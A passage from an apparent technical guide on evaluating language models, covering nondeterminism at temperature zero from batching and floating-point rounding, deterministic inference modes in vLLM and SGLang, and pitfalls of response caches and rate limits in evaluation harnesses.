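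The remaining 318 calls were invalid, some because the model called tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that fit the available tools. The service also renames the identifiers of earlier tool calls, because unfamiliar ones can mislead the model. These safeguards don't come with the downloaded weights. A score of 100% valid calls is therefore correct for Moonshot's served model but would be misleading as a description of the weights.

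A model's name, without the engine it ran on, is usually enough to interpret large differences in scores. In Pape and colleagues' experiment, 19 of the 20 orderings stayed the same when the engine changed, and if one model scores 90% on GSM8K and another 75%, the first is usually better at it. The engine matters more when scores are close or an engine has bad defaults. On GPQA-Diamond, the median gap between the best and worst engine was 4.08 points. Two engines picked at random would usually differ by less, but a 2-point lead between models on unnamed engines is still weak evidence.

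An evaluator testing an open model can specify the weights by citing the exact revision of the published files, then run them on a known engine. Outsiders can test a closed model only as a provider serves it, and several providers may offer the same model. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 through Anthropic's interface and through Amazon Bedrock, with the same version and settings. The full output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic and on 2 through Amazon. The label the task required varied on 4 prompts through Anthropic and none through Amazon, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers detected no difference between routes for the other six models in the study.

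Results can depend on when a model is tested as well as on which provider serves it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies change the systems behind their interfaces without announcing it, which can alter the output even when the model's name stays the same. Two evaluators who test the same closed model a month apart may therefore be measuring different systems, and neither can inspect the engine to check.

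## Why output varies at temperature zero

A model's output can change with the engine, but it can also differ between two identical requests to the same engine, even at temperature 0. This is surprising because greedy decoding makes no random draws, and the engine computes the probabilities from the weights and the text so far. Both runs start with the same weights and text, so they should produce the same first token, then the same second token, and so on.

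The computed probabilities depend on the order in which the engine adds numbers, as well as on the weights and the text. That order can change with the other requests the engine is handling at the same time.

### How the order of a sum can change the text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

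Engines often run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added together first, and exactly 1 if either is added to 1 first. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

Each logit is the result of a very large number of such additions. The rounding usually doesn't matter because the top token's logit is much higher than the others, but sometimes the top two are nearly equal. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the same MMLU question several times. At the 280th step, one logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest BF16 can represent between numbers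 of that size. After such a reversal, the two runs continue from different text, and their outputs rarely converge again.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly more digits. The two formats gave different text for 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two tokens had exactly equal logits in BF16. In a matched set of answers that agreed, the top token's logit was typically 5.9 higher than the second token's. Across the study's models and benchmarks, the two formats gave different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, although repeated runs in the same format were identical.

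### How other people's requests change the sum

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to parallel threads on the GPU, which can finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company, argues that this is usually the wrong explanation. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The operations that a model needs to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the engine receives the same set of requests. In practice, the set changes:

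1. The engine groups requests from different users into a batch, because a GPU can process many together for little more than the cost of one.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many requests have arrived, so it changes with the load on the server.
3. For each operation, the engine runs a kernel, a small program on the GPU. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add up the partial results.
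4. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. In the three-digit example, one core working alone gets 1,000 + 4 + 4 = 1,000. If a second core adds the two 4s separately, the total is 1,010.

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Most standard kernels are not, so an engine can be deterministic for someone who controls every request while its output looks random to a user who can't see the other requests.

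Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

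This also helps explain why the five engines compared in the previous section, which processed one question at a time, usually produced the same score with all twelve seeds. But output can vary even when requests run alone. On an H100 GPU, Qi and colleagues got more than one text from the same prompt in a batch of one. The variation disappeared when they stopped using NVIDIA's cuDNN library for attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens. They didn't identify the cause inside the library, so the older explanation may still be right in some cases.

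### Experts, attention backends and prefix caches

Verma tested several possible sources of variation on vLLM with greedy decoding. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the answer from the batch of 8 differed, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the experiment, all five setups produced the same text, so the result shows that batching can change an answer but doesn't show how often this happens.

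Mixture-of-experts models might be more sensitive to small numerical changes. Each of their expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and selects a few for each token, so a tiny change could send a token through different experts. In Verma's first run, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four different texts across the five set-ups, compared with two for Qwen3-8B, which has no expert layers. In five repeats, the counts fell to two for Qwen3-30B-A3B and one for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B, which also has no expert layers, gave two, while the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8. This is weak evidence for extra sensitivity because the models differ in many other ways and Verma didn't record which experts the models used.

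The attention backend, the set of kernels that computes attention, had a clearer effect. Switching from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed the text of 39% of GSM8K answers for Llama 3.1 8B, 43% for Mistral 7B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. When Verma reran Qwen3-8B on the same backend, fewer than 1% of its answers changed, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the difference. An engine may choose the backend automatically based on the GPU, so moving to another machine can change it.

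The prefix cache can also change the output. It stores computations for a beginning that prompts share, such as the same instructions and solved examples, and reusing them can change how the engine groups its sums. The engine still generates each answer afresh, whereas a response cache returns an old one. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel processes 128 tokens in four blocks of 32. If 80 of the tokens are in the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest, so it combines five partial sums instead of four.

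Verma found that turning on the prefix cache changed 30% of Mistral 7B's answers, 41.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 51.5% of Qwen3-8B's. Turning it off can slow evaluation, though. When 40 queries shared a beginning of about 3,000 tokens, the cache made them five to eight times faster. It didn't affect speed when the engine processed identical prompts together in one batch.

### How much the scores move

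When the output text changes, the final answer often stays the same. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran GSM8K's 1,319 test problems on SGLang with greedy decoding at three loads: 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 790 texts changed between loads, but only 33 final answers did. For Llama 3.1 70B, 484 texts and 16 final answers changed.

Verma measured how the prefix cache affected scores on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions. The table compares these results with those of Xin and colleagues and with Verma's test of attention backends on 256 questions.

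| What changed | Model | Texts that changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server load | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.9% | 93.7% to 94.0% |
| Server load | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7% | 94.6% to 94.9% |
| Attention backend | Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 90.2% and 92.6% |
| Prefix cache | Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | Down 0.1 points |
| Prefix cache | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | Up 0.9 points |
| Prefix cache | Qwen3.5 9B | 33.9% | No change |

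The attention backends differ by six questions in a single run, which is too little to show that one is better. The changes in score from the prefix cache are smaller than their variation across the five sets of questions. Even so, with the cache on, Qwen3-8B went from right to wrong on about 1.5% of the questions and from wrong to right on about 1.4%.

Small benchmarks with long answers are much less stable. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the accuracy of DeepSeek's small reasoning model across the configurations.

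| Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is nearly three problems. If the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. An estimate from 12 runs is rough, but it suggests that "deterministic" greedy scores can vary about as much as scores from random sampling.

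Longer answers are more likely to vary because each token can change between runs. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, about 26% of 300-token answers would differ, as would almost every 10,000-token answer. A reasoning model may also try a different approach after an early change, which gives it more ways to reach a different final answer than a model that writes a few lines of arithmetic.

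The experiment shows that precision matters, but not how much of the variation came from batch size alone, since the hardware changed too. On MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers differed somewhere across the configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

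### What a seed fixes

Setting a seed, a common response to varying output, normally does nothing at temperature 0, because the engine makes no random draws. Above temperature 0, a seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities they are compared with. Suppose an engine picks the letter C if its random number is below C's probability, and B otherwise. With a random number of 0.6005, it picks C if C's probability is 0.601, but B if rounding has lowered that probability to 0.600. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of this effect on several types of GPU, found that such differences in token probabilities can significantly change text generated above temperature 0.

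Even with a fixed seed, a request may not get the same random numbers on every run. If all requests draw from one shared sequence, the numbers a request gets depend on which other requests the engine processes and in what order. SGLang avoids this dependence by accepting a separate seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang uses the seed to compute a noise value for each token, adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest sum.

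Default seeds can also spoil an evaluation that repeats each question. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the engine's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the request sets another. An evaluator who sends each question five times at temperature 1 without setting seeds would get the same answer five times, and might conclude that the model is perfectly consistent. vLLM's seed defaults to 0, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, so restarting the engine for each repeat can cause a similar problem. Each repeat needs its own seed, and the evaluator should record all of them.

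### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer a mode that uses batch-invariant kernels. vLLM users turn it on by setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel hardware. An earlier version of the page listed the H100 as the minimum. The developers have tested the feature on a long list of models, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and many Qwen and Llama models. Other models may work, but the developers don't guarantee it.

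vLLM's documentation used to warn that a server taking requests over a network could not give reproducible results, because its scheduling was too hard to control. Batch invariance now makes this possible. For a fixed set of requests run directly on the evaluator's machine, vLLM also has a cheaper option that fixes the scheduling instead. Either way, the guarantee covers only runs on the same hardware with the same version of vLLM.

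The option `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns on SGLang's deterministic mode. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, tested it by sampling 50 times with varying batches. Some prompts produced up to 18 different texts in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. The first release supported only dense models, but the current documentation includes a mixture-of-experts example. In deterministic mode, prefix caching works with most supported attention backends but not with FlashInfer, which SGLang may select by default on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

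Xin and colleagues found a gap in SGLang's guarantee for seeded sampling. A request's output stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but it changed in all 20 tests when another request used greedy decoding or top-p. An evaluator who needs identical text should therefore not let two benchmarks with different sampling settings share a server.

Measurements of the cost vary widely:

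| Deterministic mode | Measured by | Workload | Time relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 1.6 times |
| SGLang, 2025 | LMSYS | 256 requests, 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and out | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| SGLang, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Chats and long documents, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
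| vLLM, 2026 | Qi and colleagues | Batches of four, 64 tokens per answer | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| vLLM, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Chats and long documents, four GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 times |

The workloads and hardware behind these figures differ, and the normal modes have also changed, so the figures don't show that the deterministic modes have become slower. The highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than the engine could answer them. On GSM8K, Xin and colleagues' results imply that SGLang's deterministic mode took roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as long per token as its normal mode. For benchmarks with short answers, this range is probably a better guide than the highest figures.

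*LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needs deterministic output, the whole batch has to use the slower deterministic kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. This is a serious problem for a company with many customers on one server, but less so for an evaluator who wants every answer to be deterministic anyway.

Researchers are working on faster methods. Xin and colleagues' Detent keeps most of the fast kernels but stops the engine from switching between them as the batch changes, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal mode. Qi and colleagues' BlockLock keeps the shape of the batch fixed, which adds 5% to 7% to vLLM's normal time. *CoRun* (2026) also fixes the shapes by padding batches to a set size, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. These figures come from each method's developers and depend heavily on the workload.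 Qi and colleagues' own version of CoRun took about three times as long as ordinary batching, but they used groups of four requests, while CoRun works best with many requests at once.

### Paying for identical text or averaging over repeats

Getting identical text from repeated runs is most useful for detecting changes. Suppose an evaluator updates a harness, expects the prompts to stay the same, and finds that 20 of 1,319 GSM8K verdicts are different. On a normal server, load could explain the difference, since load alone changed 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers. On a deterministic server with the same engine and hardware, different output would show that the new harness sends different requests. If the output is the same, the scoring must have changed.

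A deterministic mode is less helpful for judging whether a new prompt is better, because changing one word also changes the calculations and can flip near-ties between tokens for reasons unrelated to the prompt's quality. Getting identical text on every run also doesn't make a score more accurate. Under heavier load, Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode each gave Qwen3-30B-A3B a stable GSM8K score, but the scores were 94.16% and 93.63%. The difference of seven questions could easily be chance, and each mode consistently applies a different but equally legitimate way of rounding.

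Sampling above temperature 0 and averaging the runs can also make a score more precise and less biased. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may not reduce the uncertainty in a score and can bias it. Suppose a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model gets a question right whenever that chance is above one half, so each question scores 0 or 1 and the variance between questions is 1/4. A single run at temperature 1 has the same variance. Averaging many runs at temperature 1 brings each question's score close to the model's actual chance, and the variance falls to 1/12. With 100 questions, this reduces the standard error from 5 points to 2.9. Repeated runs at temperature 0 can't provide this gain. Greedy decoding produced the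 bias on the planet question in the first section, where it turned a 60% chance of a right answer into a certainty.

Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs above temperature 0, reported with the average accuracy, answer length and error bars. For evaluators who can afford only one greedy run, they recommend FP32. Their own data support averaging. The DeepSeek model's AIME score varied by 9.15 points across configurations with one greedy run in BF16, but by only 1.72 points when they averaged 16 sampled runs and by 0.37 with 64. (The sampled runs covered six configurations instead of 12, so the comparison is not exact.)

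For ranking models, repeated runs are usually a better use of money than a deterministic mode. If a deterministic mode doubles the running time, the evaluator could instead run every question twice in normal mode and get some idea of how much the score varies. Repeats also work with closed models, whose providers, according to *GYROval*, offer no deterministic mode. Deterministic modes are worth the extra running time for debugging, for audits that must reproduce an exact answer, and when a single verdict has consequences.

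With an open model, an evaluator can also combine repeated runs with deterministic mode by giving each repeat a different seed. The average then accounts for the model's randomness, and someone with the same hardware and software can regenerate every answer.

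## Storing and reusing model responses

A response cache stores a model's finished answers and returns them when the same request comes again, so an evaluator who changes only the extractor doesn't need new answers from the model. For each request, the harness computes a cache key from the inputs that determine whether two requests count as the same. If the cache already has an answer under that key (a hit), the harness reuses it. Otherwise (a miss), the harness calls the model and stores the result.

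If the cache key omits a detail that affects the response, the cache can return an answer to a different prompt or from a different model. The run still finishes, faster than it otherwise would, and produces a plausible score.

### Response caches and other caches

Unlike a response cache, the prefix cache described in the previous section saves computation but not answers, so the model must still answer every question. Model providers offer prefix caching as a discount called prompt caching, which OpenAI turns on by default for supported models. From GPT-5.6 onward, storing the beginning of a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back usually costs a tenth. The stored text must be at least 1,024 tokens long. Suppose 200 questions share 3,000 tokens of instructions and solved examples. Without the discount, the evaluator pays for 600,000 tokens of shared input. If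 one request stores the shared text and the other 199 reuse it, the cost is equivalent to 3,000 × (1.25 + 19.9), or about 63,000 tokens at the normal price.

Inspect has similarly named options for both kinds of cache. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Caching*, `--cache` turns on the response cache, while `--cache-prompt=false` turns off Anthropic's prompt caching. Someone who used only `--cache-prompt=false` to get fresh responses could still receive cached ones.

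lm-evaluation-harness also has two options that are easy to mix up. `use_cache` stores the model's answers, and `cache_requests` stores the prompts that the harness has built from a dataset. Stored prompts let the next run start sooner but don't save any calls to the model. After editing a benchmark, users can set `cache_requests` to "refresh" to rebuild them.

### Cheaper reruns and rescoring

If 1,000 answers cost $30, an evaluator who revises the extractor ten times and calls the model again each time spends another $300. Reusing cached answers avoids that cost and isolates the effect of the extractor. In the first section's invented example, 66 of 1,000 verdicts changed between two runs of the same set-up, which could easily hide the effect of a revision that corrects ten verdicts.

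*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a harness for datasets of up to millions of questions. It has a "replay" mode for rescoring, which raises an error if a response is not in the cache. If an evaluator accidentally changed the prompt for 50 of 1,000 questions while revising the answer extractor, a run with a normal cache would combine 50 new answers with 950 old ones into a single score, but replay mode would stop the run. Rescoring a finished log, which Inspect supports, avoids this problem because the log already pairs each answer with its question.

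### What the key has to contain

The cache key must contain everything that can change the answer. This includes the exact model version, the engine or service that runs it, and the full prompt, including the system message, solved examples, images and tool definitions. It also includes every sampling setting, the token limit, the stop sequences and the reasoning effort. If the evaluator wants several independent answers to one question, the key also needs a repeat number. The reference answer and the extractor can be left out because the model never receives them.

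A harness can't include everything that matters, because it usually doesn't know which engine a company is running and never knows the server's load.

Leaving a relevant input out of the cache key is worse than including an unnecessary one. The omission makes the cache silently return the wrong answer, whereas an unnecessary input only causes an extra call. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* gives examples of unnecessary misses in the router's own cache. A request that sets temperature to the default of 1.0 has a different key from one that leaves it out, and reordering a request's fields also changes the key.

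NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator avoids the problem with field order by sorting the request's fields before computing a hash, according to NVIDIA's *Caching*. The hash is a 64-character string that is practically certain to change if any part of the request does. Other harnesses, such as lmms-eval and lighteval, select the inputs to the key individually, according to lmms-eval's *Response Cache* and Hugging Face's *Caching System*. For each documented key, the table shows one change that would leave the key the same.

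| Harness | What separates stored answers | A change that could return an old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Model name and address, messages, repeat number, settings, tools | A company points the model name to a new version |
| lmms-eval | Model, benchmark name and configuration, question ID, 12 settings | Someone corrects a question but keeps its ID |
| Spark-LLM-Eval | Prompt, model, provider, temperature, token limit | The evaluator changes top-p |
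| lighteval | Model name, model configuration and settings, benchmark name | Someone edits the prompt but keeps the benchmark's name |
| NeMo Evaluator | The whole request body | A different server uses the same model name |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Request type, prompt and settings, in a file the user chooses | The user tests another model with the same file |

The lmms-eval case can directly lower a score. Suppose the maintainers of a 1,000-question benchmark replace 40 faulty images and update the reference answers. The configuration file doesn't change, so neither does the cache key, and the harness compares the model's answers about the old images with the new reference answers. If the model would have gotten 80% of the 40 corrected questions right, its score could be up to 3.2 points too low. FlagEvalMM, a harness for models that process images, avoids this error by computing its key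 from the text, images and parameters themselves (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

lmms-eval's list of settings also includes the repetition penalty but not the frequency penalty or reasoning effort. Changing either of those could return old answers unless the change also affects the benchmark's configuration or the model's.

Spark-LLM-Eval's published cache key does not include top-p, so an evaluator who tried five values of top-p at the same temperature would get the first run's answers every time. The evaluator might conclude from the five identical scores that top-p makes no difference.

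In lm-evaluation-harness's published cache code, the key omits the model, so only the cache file separates one model's answers from another's. If a user tests model A and then model B with the same benchmark, settings and file, B gets A's answers and exactly the same score. Each model, engine and revision of the weights therefore needs its own file.

An engine upgrade can cause the same problem in Inspect if the model's name and address don't change. An evaluator who reruns a benchmark to test whether a new version of vLLM changes the score would get the old version's cached answers. Inspect lets users add their own named values to the cache key, such as the engine's version.

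### Several repeats from one stored answer

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. The chance that five independent attempts all fail is $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, so the expected score is 96.9%. If the cache returns the first answer for all five attempts, they succeed or fail together, and the expected score is 50%.

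When the evaluator averages the repeats instead, copied answers leave the expected score unchanged but make it look more precise than it is. With 200 questions, a 50% chance on each and four independent answers per question, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{800}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

If each of 200 answers appears four times, the 800 results contain only 200 independent draws, so the standard error is 3.5 points. An evaluator who counts all 800 as independent would report 1.8 points. If two models tested this way are 6 points apart, the gap would appear to be 2.4 times its standard error, which most people would call significant, when it is actually 1.2 times.

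This happened in lmms-eval, whose old cache identified an answer within each benchmark only by the question's ID, so every repeat above temperature 0 silently received the same answer. The developers called it a "data corruption bug" and fixed it in version 0.6.1, according to EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *Releases*. Version 0.6 had just introduced measures of how consistently a model answers the same question at temperature 0.7, and with the old cache turned on, any model would have looked perfectly consistent.

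One remedy is to include the repeat number in the cache key. Inspect does this by default, and promptfoo, a tool for testing prompts, keeps a separate part of its cache for each repeat. A rerun then returns the answer saved for each repeat rather than a new sample, so promptfoo's *Caching* recommends turning the cache off to get fresh answers. Setting `per_epoch=False` in Inspect removes the separation, so repeats of a question share one cached answer again.

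lmms-eval now uses a different remedy and caches generated answers only if the request asks for deterministic output. It calls the model every time if the temperature is above 0 or if the request asks for sampling or several answers. This keeps repeats separate, but a rerun with sampling saves nothing.

Even at temperature 0, a model's responses can vary, for example with server load, but a cache returns the same stored response each time. An evaluator who ran a benchmark five times with a cache would see no variation and might conclude that the set-up is deterministic. To measure variation, the evaluator has to turn the cache off.

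The settings also don't always show whether an answer is random. Requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra normally leave out the temperature, and lmms-eval's documented rule treats such requests as deterministic unless another setting enables sampling. The cache could then store a randomly sampled answer and return it on every rerun.

lm-evaluation-harness checks only whether the request sets `do_sample`, the option that turns on sampling. Suppose a benchmark asks for five repeats at temperature 0.7 but doesn't set `do_sample`, and the adapter sends the temperature to a service that samples anyway. On the first run, the harness looks up all five requests before it calls the model. All five miss, and the model produces five separate answers. They share a key, so the file keeps only the last one. On the second run, all five requests receive that answer. An evaluator who had checked only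 the first run would have found nothing wrong.

Including a repeat number in the cache key is the better remedy because it works whether or not the output is deterministic. Giving each repeat its own seed has the same effect if the key includes the seed, but several leading models don't accept a seed.

A router's cache can return the same answer for every repeat of a prompt, even if the harness's own cache key is correct. OpenRouter's cache is off by default, but a request can turn it on directly or through a saved preset. It then returns stored answers at any temperature. Inspect includes the repeat number in its local cache key but not in the request, so the router receives five repeats as identical requests. If they arrive one after another, they all get the same answer. If they arrive together, they can all miss the cache and get separate answers, so the score can depend on how many requests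 the harness sends at once. A header on each response shows whether it came from the cache, and cached responses report zero tokens used.

### Empty and failed answers

Suppose a service fault during a run causes blank answers to 50 of 1,000 questions. If the harness stores those blanks, every rerun marks the questions wrong, so the score looks reproducible even though it is up to 5 percentage points too low.

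promptfoo and lmms-eval therefore don't store empty answers. lmms-eval also rejects answers that contain only spaces and log-likelihood results in the wrong format. OpenRouter stores only responses with a success status, but a service can send a blank answer with that status too.

Not storing empty answers causes a different bias when the model itself produces them, for example because its reasoning used up the token limit. A model might leave 10% of its answers empty at random and get 80% of the others right. Its first run on 1,000 questions would score 720, or 72%. On a rerun, the cache returns the 900 stored answers and the model retries the other 100 questions. It answers 90 of those and gets 72 right, which raises the score to 79.2%. A third run would raise it to about 79.9%, although a run without the cache would still score 72%.

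The harness can avoid both errors by checking why the model stopped. If the model reached its token limit or ended normally, the empty answer is a result and the harness should cache it. If the connection failed or the service returned an error, the harness should not cache the answer. This depends on the service reporting the reason accurately, so an evaluator should read some of the empty answers before deciding whether to keep them.

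### Simultaneous requests and shared files

Two identical requests can both miss the cache if the second arrives before the cache has stored the answer to the first. OpenRouter doesn't combine such requests and charges for both. The double miss may also change the score on a rerun. Suppose a benchmark contains the same question twice and the harness uses the text as the key. On the first run, the model answers one copy correctly and the other incorrectly. The cache keeps whichever answer it stores last, so on the rerun both copies are right or both are wrong. lmms-eval's key avoids this problem if the copies have different question IDs.

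A harness that runs several processes at once also has to prevent them from overwriting one another's results. If two processes read the same file, each add an answer and then save their own version, the later save erases the other process's answer. lm-evaluation-harness avoids this by giving every process its own file, but if a rerun uses a different number of processes, some may look for an answer in the wrong file and call the model again.

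lmms-eval gives each run its own folder and merges the results into a shared file after the run. Only one process can merge at a time, because it has to hold a lock on the shared file. To survive a crash, the harness first appends each answer to a text file and then copies it to the database. When it starts again, it adds any stored answers that are in the text file but missing from the database.

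### Returning answers in the original order

After checking the cache, the harness sends the model only the requests that have no stored response. It then has to combine the stored and new responses in the original order, because code that pairs responses with questions by position would otherwise score them against the wrong reference answers.

Suppose a run has five questions, and the cache has answers to questions 2 and 4. lm-evaluation-harness makes a list with five places, fills the second and fourth, and leaves the others open. When the model returns answers to questions 1, 3 and 5, the harness puts each one in the next open place, so all five answers are in the same order as the questions.

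The harness assumes that the adapter returns a value other than Python's `None` for every request. If the adapter returned `None` for question 1, the harness would treat that place as still open and assign the answer for question 3 to question 1, and the answer for question 5 to question 3. The fault would be in the adapter, because the documentation requires a string for each generated answer, but the harness wouldn't raise an error during that run.

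lmms-eval's documentation still includes a short example for its old cache that doesn't restore the order. The code makes a list of the stored answers and appends the new ones:

| Question | Answer it should get | Answer by position in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fault would be hard to find because it appears only when hits and misses are mixed. A first run has no hits, and a complete rerun has no misses, so both return responses in the right order. But if only question 1 of 1,000 is missing from the cache, each question gets the answer to the next one, and the last gets the answer to the first. On a four-option benchmark with evenly distributed correct letters, a model that should score 80% would score about 25%.

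The example doesn't prove that any published score was wrong, since code for the models that used the old cache could have restored the order elsewhere. EvolvingLMMs-Lab removed the functions in version 0.6.1 and called the old cache buggy, but mentioned only the copied repeats in its explanation. The current cache replaces those functions, so the example is mainly a warning for people who write their own caches.

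### How long to keep an answer

Expiry times limit how long a cache can reuse outdated answers after a change that its key doesn't include. Inspect keeps answers for one week by default, and promptfoo keeps them for 14 days. OpenRouter's default is five minutes, with a maximum of 24 hours.

Keeping stored responses for a week can still be too long if the model's name is an alias. Suppose an evaluator stores answers to 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions on Monday, and the company points the alias to a new version on Wednesday. When the evaluator runs all 1,000 questions on Friday, the harness reuses the 600 stored answers and gets the other 400 from the new version. If the old version gets 80% right and the new one 90%, the result is 480 + 360 = 840 correct answers, or 84%, which isn't the score of either version. The UK AI Security Institute recommends using a name with an explicit version,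 such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, so that a new version has a new cache key.

Stored answers from an open model run on the evaluator's own machine don't become outdated as long as the key or the file identifies the exact weights and engine. It then makes sense to keep them indefinitely, especially for an audit that may need to rescore them years later. Spark-LLM-Eval's storage lets users query the cache as it was at an earlier date, which helps if later runs have added or replaced answers.

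Inspect lets users set the expiry of stored responses to "never", but before version 0.3.286 (October 28, 2026), it sometimes used one week instead. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this could happen when Inspect read the setting back from a log, and it also happened when someone applied the setting to an eval set, a group of evaluations that run together. An evaluator who wanted to keep an eval set's answers for a later audit could have lost access to them after seven days. If the model was closed, the company might have withdrawn that version by the time of the audit, making it impossible to generate the answers again.

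## Parallel requests, rate limits and failed calls

A response cache saves only the calls that a harness has already made. The harness has to send the rest to the model, and it sends many at once because most of each call is spent waiting. If a reasoning model takes 30 seconds per answer, 1,000 questions take more than eight hours one at a time, but ten minutes with 50 requests running at once. Sending too many at once causes some to fail, and how the harness handles failures can change the score.

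### What limits the number of requests

Most providers limit both the requests and the tokens an account can use per minute. Mitra tested Spark-LLM-Eval with limits of 10,000 requests and 2 million tokens per minute. If each request used 1,000 tokens, the account would reach the token limit after 2,000 requests and never reach the request limit.

Under a per-minute quota, the number of simultaneous requests depends on both the quota and how long each answer takes. At 2,000 requests per minute, 200 are open at once if answers take 6 seconds, and 1,000 if they take 30.

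Spark-LLM-Eval divides the quotas equally among its workers, the processes that send requests. Each worker has an allowance that shrinks with every request and refills steadily, and the worker waits when its allowance runs out. With ten workers, each can send 1,000 requests per minute, and if one finishes early, the others can't use its share. In the published algorithm, each worker also starts with a full allowance. A fast worker could therefore send 1,000 requests immediately and another 1,000 during the first minute as its allowance refills, so rate-limit errors can still occur.

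Inspect instead limits how many requests it sends to each model at once. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Parallelism*, Inspect has separate limits for questions in progress, benchmarks running together, local processes and sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can run code). By default, the limit on questions follows the limit on requests. A higher limit on questions makes sense if they involve running code, because the model can work on some while code runs for others. But Inspect then writes finished questions to the log less often. If all 100 questions of a benchmark are in progress at once, an interruption may leave very few finished questions to recover.

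### How Inspect adjusts the limit

By default, Inspect finds the right number of simultaneous requests by trial and error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Concurrency* describes the algorithm, which works roughly like this:

1. Start with a limit of 20 requests in flight.
2. Double the limit while the provider keeps up, to a maximum of 100.
3. If the provider returns status code 429, which means "too many requests", multiply the limit by 0.8, but don't go below 10. Wait at least 15 seconds before cutting it again.
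4. After that, raise the limit by 5% for each round of requests without problems.

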